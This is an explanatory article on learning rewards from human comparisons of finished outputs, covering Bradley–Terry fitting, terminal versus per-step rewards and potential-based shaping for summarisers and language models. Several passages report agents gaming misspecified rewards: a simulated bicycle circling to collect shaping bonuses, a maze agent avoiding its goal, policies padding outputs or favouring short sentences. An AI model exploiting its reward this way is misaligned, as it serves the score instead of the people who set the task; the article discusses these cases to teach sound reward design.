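# Learning a reward from preferences over whole outputs when reward comes only at the end

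## Outputs built step by step and judged at the end

Learning a reward from preferences is a way to train a machine on tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to define. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of ten news articles, but most people can read two summaries and say which they prefer. Given enough of these choices, one program can fit a function that scores any summary, and another can learn to write summaries that score well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers train chatbots this way, and researchers have used the method for summarisers, video-game players and simulated robots.

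These systems build their output one piece at a time, but only the finished output is judged. A summariser that copies sentences from its sources picks them one by one, and a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A forty-token summary takes forty choices but gets a single score, and training must use that score to determine which choices to encourage.

### Building an output as a decision process

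The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state follows an action, and a reward for each action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. When a system builds an output step by step, the state is the input together with the prefix, which is everything built so far. The action is the next step, such as adding a particular sentence or token. Adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so only the choice of step can be random. An episode is one run from the empty prefix to a finished output, and it ends with a special "finish" action.

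The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each possible next step a probability. The return is the sum of all rewards received during the episode. Many reinforcement-learning problems also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it comes. The discounted return from T rewards is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T,

and with γ = 1 it is the plain sum. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

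Ryang and Abekawa (2012), in *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning*, brought this machinery to text summarisation, by their account for the first time. Their task was extractive: the summary consists of sentences copied whole from the source documents. A state in their system holds the sentences chosen so far, a record of the actions taken, and a flag for whether the summary is finished. There is one "insert" action for each source sentence, and one "finish" action. No sentence can go in twice, and once the summary exceeds the length limit, "finish" is the only action left. The rewards are:

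- the score of the whole summary, if the action is "finish" and the summary is within the limit;
- a penalty of −1, if the action is "finish" and the summary is too long;
- zero for every other action.

They chose this set-up for a practical reason. Integer linear programming, the exact optimisation method of the day, needs a score that can be broken up into simple terms. A readability score might be easy to compute for a complete text but very hard to break up this way. Reinforcement learning needs only the final score, however it is computed.

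Their experiment still used a simple score: the total relevance of the chosen sentences to the documents, weighted by 0.9, minus the total similarity between every pair of chosen sentences, weighted by 0.1. They tested on 50 clusters of ten documents from DUC2004, a summarisation competition, and limited each summary to 665 bytes. They evaluated the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording of a human-written reference summary appears in the system's summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order. The learned policies reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.390, compared with 0.383 for the best competition entry and 0.347 for integer linear programming.

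That last figure is odd because integer linear programming had found the summaries with the highest possible score, yet the learned policies produced better summaries with somewhat lower scores. Ryang and Abekawa attributed this to the features their program used to describe a summary. Rioux, Hasan and Chali (2014), in *Fear the REAPER*, suspected the score itself. They kept the learning algorithm and the features but replaced the similarity measure inside the score with one based on shared word sequences, and ROUGE-1 rose to 0.403. Some gain on ROUGE was to be expected, since their measure borrows its formulas from ROUGE, but the result still supports their view that a policy can only be as good as the score it learns from, and that a hand-written score may be a poor one.

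Ryang and Abekawa trained a new policy for every cluster, whereas Mollá (2017), in *Towards the Use of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Global Policy*, trained a single policy for all inputs, on biomedical questions with accompanying text. The policy goes through the source sentences in order and selects or skips each one. The reward is zero until the last decision, after which it is the ROUGE-L score of the whole summary. The more common approach was to train a classifier to label each sentence as worth including or not. Mollá objected that the classifier with the fewest errors on single sentences might not produce the best summary.

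Most games have no equivalent of the "finish" action. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) notes that in game playing the environment usually ends an episode, whereas a summariser has to learn how many sentences are enough. Its system therefore has a "stop" action among its choices, as does the later summariser *MemSum* (2021).

### The same form in language models

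Put tokens in place of sentences and the description carries over. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give an exact version. The state is the prompt x plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and a special end-of-sequence token does the work of "finish". If y is the complete response, the reward is R(x, y) when the end token appears and zero at every earlier token. The policy's probability of writing the whole response is the product of its probabilities for the separate tokens:

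π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The reward is given for y as a whole, but by this identity, raising the probability of y means raising the probabilities of individual tokens.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with one token per step and a reward only for the entire summary. *Hista and Numca* (2026) and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) use the same setup, and in both an episode ends at the end token or at a maximum length.

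The search is far larger when a policy writes text token by token than when it selects whole sentences. *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 265 sentences per DUC2004 cluster. That allows about three million different sets of three sentences, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^188 strings of forty tokens. No one can score more than a tiny fraction of those strings, so the policy has to generalise from the few it tries.

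All of these systems set γ to 1 because a smaller value would shrink the final reward as outputs get longer. If γ were 0.99, a forty-token summary would keep 68% of its final reward, and a thousand-token answer less than 0.01%. A policy trained on positive scores would then gain by stopping early, whether or not the text was complete. A preference for short outputs may be reasonable, but it should be part of the score, where people can see it and debate it.

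### Delayed, sparse, terminal and absent reward

The literature uses "sparse" and "delayed" loosely, so it helps to give each term one fixed meaning. Many papers blame "sparse reward" for slow learning, but Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, found that only a handful of them define it. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) reserves "delayed" for rewards that come only at the end of an episode, and uses "sparse" for those that come neither immediately nor at the end. Rioux and colleagues also call a reward at the end "delayed", while others use the word for any reward that comes late.

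A reward is **delayed** if it arrives some steps after the step it is for. Delayed rewards can still be frequent. For example, a summariser might receive a mark for every sentence, always two sentences late.

A reward is **sparse** if it is zero almost everywhere. More precisely, Molinghen and Lenaerts call a reward sparse if the fraction of possible state transitions that carry a reward above the usual level is far below one. A sparse reward can still be immediate, as when a summariser earns a point as soon as it includes the one sentence naming the election winner, and nothing for any other sentence.

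The difference affects learning. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained software agents in a small grid world where they must block laser beams so that others can pass. The agents received a bonus the first time each of them crossed a beam, delayed by zero to four moves depending on the version. Reward density was the same in all five versions, but the agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner. In a separate maze with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, the researchers disabled up to four unrewarded moves. That raised the density slightly, but a randomly moving agent then reached the exit less often. Both environments are simple, but a counterexample is enough to show that density alone does not measure how hard a task is.

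A **terminal** reward comes once, when the output is finished, and the reward at every earlier step is zero. It is the extreme case of both delay and sparsity. In a summary of 40 tokens, counting the end marker, the first 39 rewards are zero, and the first token's effect on the reward appears 39 steps later. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this an "episodic" reward.

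The fourth notion concerns what the reward measures, regardless of when it arrives. A reward is **absent per step** when it measures a quality that belongs to the whole output and to no single step. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses chess to distinguish this from a late reward. It is hard to say what reward each move should get, but easy to score the result of the game. A late reward is well defined for every step, and the system receives it after a wait. If the reward is absent per step, the system only ever receives a number for the whole output, and someone has to invent any division of that number among the steps.

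Coherence is one such quality. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate a summary's coherence by how easy it is to read on its own, and a sentence that reads well after one opening may make no sense after another. Repetition is similar, since no sentence is repetitive by itself. *Multi-document Summarization with Maximal Marginal Relevance-guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines a reward for each extracted sentence, based on its overlap with the reference summary, with a final reward for the complete summary that accounts for redundancy.

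Some qualities that don't show in a single sentence can still be judged before the summary is finished, though. Ryang and Abekawa's formula measures redundancy between pairs of sentences, so a system could penalize a repetition as soon as it adds the second sentence of a pair. Whether a summary is coherent may depend on how it ends, in which case it can't be judged from a partial summary.

Whether reward is delayed and sparse also depends on what counts as a step. *BanditSum* (2018) treats the choice of a whole extractive summary as one action, so each episode is one step long and the score comes immediately after that action. The score is still for the whole summary, though, so it does not show how much each sentence contributed.

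### Two summaries, A and B

The arguments that follow use an invented example in which the input is a set of news reports about a bridge and the output is a three-sentence summary. The scores run from 0 to 10 and show how a reader would rate the text if it stopped at that point.

| Sentences so far | Sentence added in A | Score of A | Sentence added in B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city closed the Mill Street bridge on Monday. | 5 | The Mill Street bridge opened in 1931. | 1 |
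| 2 | Engineers had found cracks in two supports. | 6 | Last week engineers found cracks in two of its original supports. | 4 |
| 3 | Repairs will take four months. | 7 | The city has closed it for four months, and its 9,000 daily users must take the ring road. | 8 |

Summary A opens with the news and improves a little with each sentence after that. Summary B opens with a fact that is nearly useless alone, but its ending explains that fact, and the finished summary is more informative than A. With a reward only at the end, A's return is 7 and B's is 8, so B ranks higher. Rewarding every prefix with its score would instead give A the larger total.

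### Fitting a score, then training on it

The numbers in the table are made up, and a real system needs a way to produce them. ROUGE needs a human-written reference for every training input, and Stiennon and colleagues cite several studies that found it agrees poorly with human judgement. The alternative is to learn the reward from human comparisons, in two stages. First, people judge which of two finished outputs for the same input is better, and a program fits a function that gives the preferred outputs higher scores. It usually does this under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring B to A is a logistic function of B's score minus A's. Second, reinforcement learning trains a policy, using the fitted function as the terminal reward. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) applied the method to one reader and one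 set of documents at a time, with as few as ten rounds of questions. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons from hired labellers and trained policies to summarise any Reddit post. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

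## Learning a score from comparisons of finished outputs

Suppose 100 readers compare the two bridge summaries, and 73 of them prefer B. The size of that majority is informative. If 99 had preferred B, it would look much better than A, and a 50–50 split would suggest that the two are about equally good. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. It gives every output y for an input x a score s(x, y), and sets the probability that a reader prefers B to A at

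P(B over A) = σ(s_B − s_A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If A scores 7 and B scores 8, B should win 73% of the time. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units, and a gap of 1 here is about 174 Elo points.

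### Fitting the scores to the choices

In practice the choices are known and the scores are not. The learned reward is usually a neural network that reads an input and a finished output and returns a number. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over all comparisons, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reader's actual choice:

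loss = −Σ ln σ(s(x, preferred output) − s(x, rejected output)).

If B's score is 1 higher than A's, a reader who picks B adds 0.31 to the loss, and a reader who picks A adds 1.31. Each comparison also pushes the gap in the direction of the reader's choice, by an amount equal to the probability the model gave the other choice. At a gap of 1, the 73 readers who chose B push it up by 0.27 each, and the 27 who chose A push it down by 0.73 each. These pushes cancel, so the fit settles there. If all 100 had chosen B, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the fit would need something to limit the gap, such as a penalty on large network weights.

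*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones, such as marks out of ten, and gave more consistent answers. Part of the reason is that a person who gives marks has to remember a scale, and the scale drifts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found the same with people who judged videos of simulated robots. They also fitted rewards to exact numerical totals, to test these against comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in size, but neither method was consistently better on Atari video games.

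Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scale. If every output for one input gains a constant c, the gap between two of them becomes (s_B + c) − (s_A + c), and c cancels. The constant can differ from input to input, so scores of 8 for a bridge summary and 5 for an election summary do not show that the bridge summary is better. The constant does not affect the choice between outputs for the same input. But a developer who discards every output that scores below 6 is relying on the constant, which no reader judged.

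The readers' inconsistency sets the unit of the scale. If readers never disagreed or erred, scores of 0, 5 and 6 would fit their choices as well as scores of 0, 5 and 100, because only the order would matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise contain more information about the reward than comparisons without noise. The extra information matters whenever a policy has to weigh an option whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose one opening sentence reliably leads to the summary that scores 5, while another leads half the time to the worst summary and half the time to the best. The second opening averages 3 on the first set of scores, which is worse than the reliable 5, and 50 on the other set, which is better.

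### One score and one kind of noise

All this assumes that a single score for each output explains the choices. If 73% of readers prefer B to A and 73% prefer C to B, the score gaps add up, and the model predicts that 88% will prefer C to A. Real groups may not fit this pattern. For example, if three readers rank three summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Similarly, if half the readers strongly want brevity and the other half strongly want detail, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if no reader had a preference.

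Existing studies give reason to expect such mixtures. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, review some in which raters applied the same written principles differently, and others in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train a system. A learned reward is therefore best read as a summary of how a particular group answered a particular question.

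The formula also makes the chance of a "wrong" choice depend only on the score gap. With a gap of 2, raters should choose the higher-scoring output 88% of the time, whether they are comparing long technical answers or short jokes. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this even for their own raters, since people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer. They assumed a 10% chance of a random response, which changes the probability to 0.9 σ(gap) + 0.05 and caps it at 95%. This reduces the effect of such mistakes on the fit. With a gap of 10, one contrary choice adds 10 to the ordinary loss but only about 3 to the adjusted one.

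Carelessness distorts gaps more readily than it distorts order. If the true gap is 2 and a third of the readers choose at random, B's share falls from 88% to 75% and the fitted gap falls to about 1.1, but B still ranks first. But if the readers are careless only with long outputs, differences between long outputs will look smaller than equally large differences between short ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result about gap sizes depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Noise also reduces performance in practice. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark with simulated judges, where two leading methods did well when the judges made no errors and much worse as their choices became more random.

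### What a judgement of the whole says about its steps

Some systems go further and treat the score as a sum of per-step rewards, s(x, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. A comparison of finished outputs then constrains only the sums. Here are three ways to divide the scores of the bridge summaries among their sentences:

| Division of the score | Rewards in A | Sum | Rewards in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
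| Everything at the end | 0, 0, 7 | 7 | 0, 0, 8 | 8 |
| Each sentence's improvement | 5, 1, 1 | 7 | 1, 3, 4 | 8 |
| Nearly everything on the opening | 9, −1, −1 | 7 | 10, −1, −1 | 8 |

All three divisions predict that 73% of readers prefer B, so they have the same loss, and data from more readers would not help tell them apart. The third division gives B's opening the highest reward in the table, though a summary that stopped after that opening would score only 1.

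Skalse and colleagues worked out how much freedom remains. Even unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories (complete episodes) determine the per-step reward only up to "potential shaping", apart from steps that can never occur. To shape a reward, choose any number Φ for each prefix, with Φ = 0 for finished outputs and the same Φ for every starting point. Then add Φ(new prefix) − Φ(old prefix) to the reward for each step. (This is the version for γ = 1.) For B, let Φ be 0 before the first sentence, 1 after it, 4 after the second and 0 at the end. The terminal rewards 0, 0, 8 become

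0 + (1 − 0) = 1, 0 + (4 − 1) = 3, 8 + (0 − 4) = 4,

which is the second row of the table. Each Φ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum stays at 8. When the state is the full prefix, there is only one way to reach it, and every division that preserves the sums can be written in this form.

Because the returns are equal, the same policy is best under every row. But the ambiguity means that a fitted per-step reward is not evidence that a particular sentence was good. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe relating a preference between trajectories to the states and actions that mattered as a general challenge. Bewley and colleagues, who trained agents to handle simulated aircraft, first use the comparisons to fit one score to each whole trajectory with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then divide the scores using a rule they chose rather than inferred from the comparisons. The rule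 gives each type of situation an average of the per-step scores of the trajectories that passed through it, weighted by the time spent there.

The stricter assumption that a sentence's reward depends on that sentence alone can remove the ambiguity. If two summaries differ in a single sentence, the difference in their scores is then the difference between those two sentences' rewards. But the assumption rules out many reasonable preferences. Suppose a good two-sentence summary names the bridge exactly once. Let n₁ and n₂ be the rewards for naming it in the first and second sentence, and o₁ and o₂ the rewards for leaving it out. The good summaries receive n₁ + o₂ and o₁ + n₂, and the bad ones n₁ + n₂ and o₁ + o₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two good summaries cannot both outscore the two bad ones.

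*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure and proves that some orderings of trajectories don't match any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Another of its examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the position. This limitation goes away if the state includes the whole prefix, because the reward for the second sentence can then depend on the first. A network that reads the entire output and returns one score doesn't have this limitation.

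### A bonus that equal lengths hide

One kind of change to the reward doesn't affect how well it fits the comparisons but does affect which policy is best. If all the outputs that readers compared have 20 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises every sum by 2. The gaps between sums stay the same, so the fit is exactly as good as before. But if a policy can decide when to finish, a 30-step output gains 3 points and a 10-step output gains 1. That 2-point difference is enough to turn an even match into a predicted 88% preference for the longer output. A policy trained on this reward would learn to pad its outputs. Subtracting 0.1 per step instead would fit the comparisons equally well, but would teach the policy to stop early.

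Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate the problem with a maze where every move earns -1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to each reward makes a move earn 1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. In their own experiments on grid tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, rewards fitted to summed scores performed catastrophically until they added a stopgap correction. Christiano and colleagues had made every episode the same length, for example by replacing "the episode ends when the robot falls over" with a penalty for falling. They said they did this because the ending of an episode gives away information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant also helps explain why fixed lengths became common practice.

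A summariser with a "finish" action produces outputs of varying length, so its developers can ask readers to compare outputs of different lengths. Adding a constant to every step's reward then changes the gap between a 30-step and a 10-step output, and the readers' choices determine what the constant should be. Developers can also remove the per-step constant by giving one score to the whole output, but if every training example had 20 steps, the network's scores for outputs of 10 or 30 steps are still guesses.

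### Learning per-step rewards from short clips

Readers could compare fragments instead, which in theory would reveal far more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of fragments of every length, including a single step against an empty fragment, determine the reward of every possible step. The proof assumes unlimited data and people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, based on each fragment's summed reward.

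Christiano and colleagues built the best-known system of this type. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description, then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. A network assigned a reward to each moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the two clips' total rewards. Meanwhile, a policy trained on the network's current rewards and supplied new clips. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

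In a few cases, policies trained on the learned reward did better than policies trained on the task's true reward. This happened by a small margin on the robotics tasks with 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was positive for any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy was rewarded sooner. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score, though a different algorithm did about as well using that score. With a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that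 stood upright.

These results show that a learned per-step reward can be easier to learn from than the official one. They are weaker evidence about human feedback, because each human-feedback curve comes from a single run and the 1,400 choices were synthetic. In the synthetic experiment, the early credit must have come from fitting the network to the choices. The fitting uses only the sum of predicted rewards in each clip, so the network could assign reward to the moments leading up to a success.

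Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and raters needed some time to work out what was going on. On the robotics tasks, training on single frames took many more comparisons to reach the same result as training on clips. On the game Q*bert, policies trained on human comparisons failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

### How people judge a fragment

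The Enduro raters gave credit for progress that had not yet earned any points. That is sensible, but it conflicts with the assumption that people add up the reward inside the clip. In the maze where each move has a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts raters to split 50–50 between them.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible choices. Write V*(state) for the total reward that the best policy would collect from that state onwards. When actions have predictable effects,

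regret = V*(start) − (reward within the segment + V*(end)).

If the agent begins 10 steps from the goal, V*(start) is −10. After two steps towards the goal, V*(end) is −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. After two steps away from the goal, V*(end) is −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Applying the logistic function to the difference in regret gives a 98% probability of preferring the clip that moves towards the goal.

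To test this on people, they built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants, recruited online, learned these values as dollar amounts, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short path segments. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 participants. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the agent's position more.

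The gap between the two models is modest. A loss of 0.57 means that a model typically gave about 57% probability to the choice a person made, and a loss of 0.62 means about 54%, so neither model predicts individual choices well. With about 180 choices or more, rewards fitted under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, rewards fitted under the regret model did so more often. The test covered only one game, whose rewards the participants had just memorised, so the results may not carry over to judging text.

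Regret has a weakness of its own, because it assumes that people know what the best choice is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Clip A costs 1 and moves left, and clip B costs 2 and makes progress towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge will prefer A. A program that knows the true layout and credits the person with the same knowledge will conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake. Their alternative is to add up the reward in the clip and the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow:

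score of a clip = reward within the clip + V(end), where V expresses the person's beliefs.

The program fits both parts, then keeps the reward and discards V. In chess, a player's fondness for capturing the queen would go into V, and the reward would reflect only winning. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation recovers the right reward if people's choices between clips agree with their preferences over the futures they expect. They also report simulations in which it worked despite false beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. A drawback is that the program must learn a second function from the same comparisons.

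Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether people could be led to judge the way a given learning program assumes they do. They used a similar delivery game and compared each intervention with a control group. The table gives the results for games with predictable moves.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
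| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

The experiment in the last row made the smallest change, which was to the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Fatigue may explain the failure in the third row, as people found regret harder to calculate and reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room to improve the fit, because the untrained control group already fitted the regret model better than the trained group fitted the summed-reward model. The tests treat all choices as independent, but choices by the same person are not,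 so the p-values for groups of nine or ten people probably overstate the certainty.

Closer agreement between people's choices and a preference model did not always produce a better reward, either. People who had learned to judge by summed reward did so, but the rewards fitted to their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what summed-reward comparisons can determine, a problem related to the hidden constant.

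These models no longer disagree when people compare finished outputs for the same input. Both outputs start from the same empty prefix, so V*(start) cancels, and nothing follows a finished output, so V*(end) is zero. Knox and colleagues point out that regret then gives exactly the same probabilities as summed reward. A person's beliefs about the future drop out of Marklund and Van Roy's formula for the same reason. For example, someone who has read all three sentences of summary B doesn't have to guess whether the writer will say more about 1931, as they would after reading only the first.

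## Why reward is withheld until the output is finished

A program can run a scoring function on a prefix as easily as on a complete text, so nothing technical forces it to wait for the end. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, nevertheless gave their summariser no reward before its "terminate" action. Until then, they reasoned, the summary is under construction and not ready for evaluation, and earlier rewards can make the results worse. Ryang and Abekawa had already given the first of these reasons when they brought the end-only reward to summarisation. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

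1. An unfinished output is not ready for judgement.
2. Rewarding unfinished outputs changes which finished output is best.
3. Therefore the reward should be zero until the output is finished.

### The experiment behind the argument

For the claim about worse results, Gao and colleagues cite a single experiment, by Rioux and colleagues, who trained the same summariser with two versions of its reward. The delayed version follows the scheme of Ryang and Abekawa: score(summary) for a finished summary, −1 for one over the length limit, and 0 otherwise. The immediate version is

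- −1 if the summary is over the length limit;
- score(summary so far) otherwise.

Both versions use the same score. The learning algorithm, TD(λ), estimates how much reward is still to come from each draft, and the policy favours sentences that lead to drafts with high estimates. The experiments used the 50 DUC2004 clusters and the usual limit of 665 bytes per summary.

With delayed reward, the summaries reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.398 and a ROUGE-L of 0.360, compared with 0.330 and 0.300 with immediate reward. The delayed ROUGE-1 is an average over ten runs that ranged from 0.393 to 0.403, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.068. With immediate reward, the summariser even scored lower than integer linear programming, which had scored 0.347 on the same data with a cruder similarity measure.

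Rioux and colleagues attributed the gap to two settings, λ = 1 and γ = 1, which they thought unsuitable for immediate reward. λ controls how much the algorithm learns from the rewards that actually followed a draft (λ = 1) rather than from its own estimate for the next draft (λ = 0), and γ is the discount factor. They also pointed out that delayed reward requires less computation, because the program computes far fewer scores.

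### A different total as well as a different time

The immediate version gave the reward earlier and also changed the total reward for each finished summary, as the two bridge summaries show.

| What the system pays | Rewards in A | Return of A | Rewards in B | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final score, at the end | 0, 0, 7 | 7 | 0, 0, 8 | **8** |
| The full score of every prefix | 5, 6, 7 | **18** | 1, 4, 8 | 13 |
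| The change in score at each sentence | 5, 1, 1 | 7 | 1, 3, 4 | **8** |

Rewarding every prefix with its full score puts A ahead by 5 points, although B is the better summary. The formula of Rioux and colleagues adds the score once more for the "finish" action, and A still leads 25 to 21.

The reason is that early improvements count several times. If the three sentences improve the score by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the prefix scores are d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and their sum is

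3d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃.

The opening sentence has three times the weight of the last one. Most of Summary A's value is in its opening, and it scores 15 + 2 + 1 = 18. Summary B gets better toward the end and scores 3 + 6 + 4 = 13.

The sum also grows with the number of sentences. Suppose two summaries both improve evenly to a final score of 8. One with four long sentences receives 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20, and one with eight short sentences receives 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. This reward therefore favors filling the 665 bytes with short sentences, regardless of the effect on the text. The policy was trained on a different task from the one ROUGE measured, so its lower result is unsurprising.

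Other settings would not have made B the target in this example. With a discount factor γ, A's return is 5 + 6γ + 7γ² and B's is 1 + 4γ + 8γ², so A leads by 4 + 2γ − γ², which is between 4 and 5 for every γ from 0 to 1. Changing λ alters how the algorithm estimates returns, but not which summary has the highest one. Better settings might still have narrowed the gap that Rioux and colleagues measured.

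The method in the last row of the table also gives reward before the end, but the changes in score add up to the final score, so B still ranks first. Premise 2 is therefore true of only one of these two ways to reward prefixes, and the experiment tested only the harmful one.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in general. They had to rule out a well-known kind of failure. Klassen (2016), in a lecture of the same title on their theorem, quotes two researchers who taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning the bonus on one half of each lap and losing nothing on the other.

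The remedy is to charge for leaving a good position exactly what the system paid for reaching it. This is the potential shaping that comparisons of whole outputs leave undetermined, with a discount factor added. If Φ(s) is the number, or potential, assigned to state s, a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that the same policies are best with or without the extra reward. This holds for any function Φ, even a badly mistaken one. When γ = 1, a change in reward that can't be detected from readers' choices between finished outputs also leaves the best policy unchanged.

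For tasks that end, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that takes a few lines. Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let G be its original discounted return. With shaping, the return is

Σ γ^i [r_(i+1) + γΦ(s_(i+1)) − Φ(s_i)], summed from i = 0 to N − 1,

= G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all intermediate states cancel. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted once, subtracts it. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Φ(s₀) is the potential of the empty prefix, which is the same for all outputs for a given input, so the policy can't affect it. If Φ(s_N) = 0 for every finished output, shaping lowers the return of every output for that input by Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change.

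The expected return of every policy also falls by that constant, so the second-best policy remains second-best. Klassen points this out because training rarely finds the best policy in practice, so a guarantee about only the best policy would be of little use.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward does not have this form, there are tasks in which adding it makes a worse policy score highest. A developer who wants to use a different kind of bonus safely therefore needs to know more about the particular task.

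### What must happen at the last step

The requirement that Φ be zero for finished outputs is easy to miss. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second ending is better, but with shaping the first gives 1000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the first scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Ng and colleagues had ruled out extra rewards for actions taken after reaching a goal, but had not considered the potential of the goal itself.

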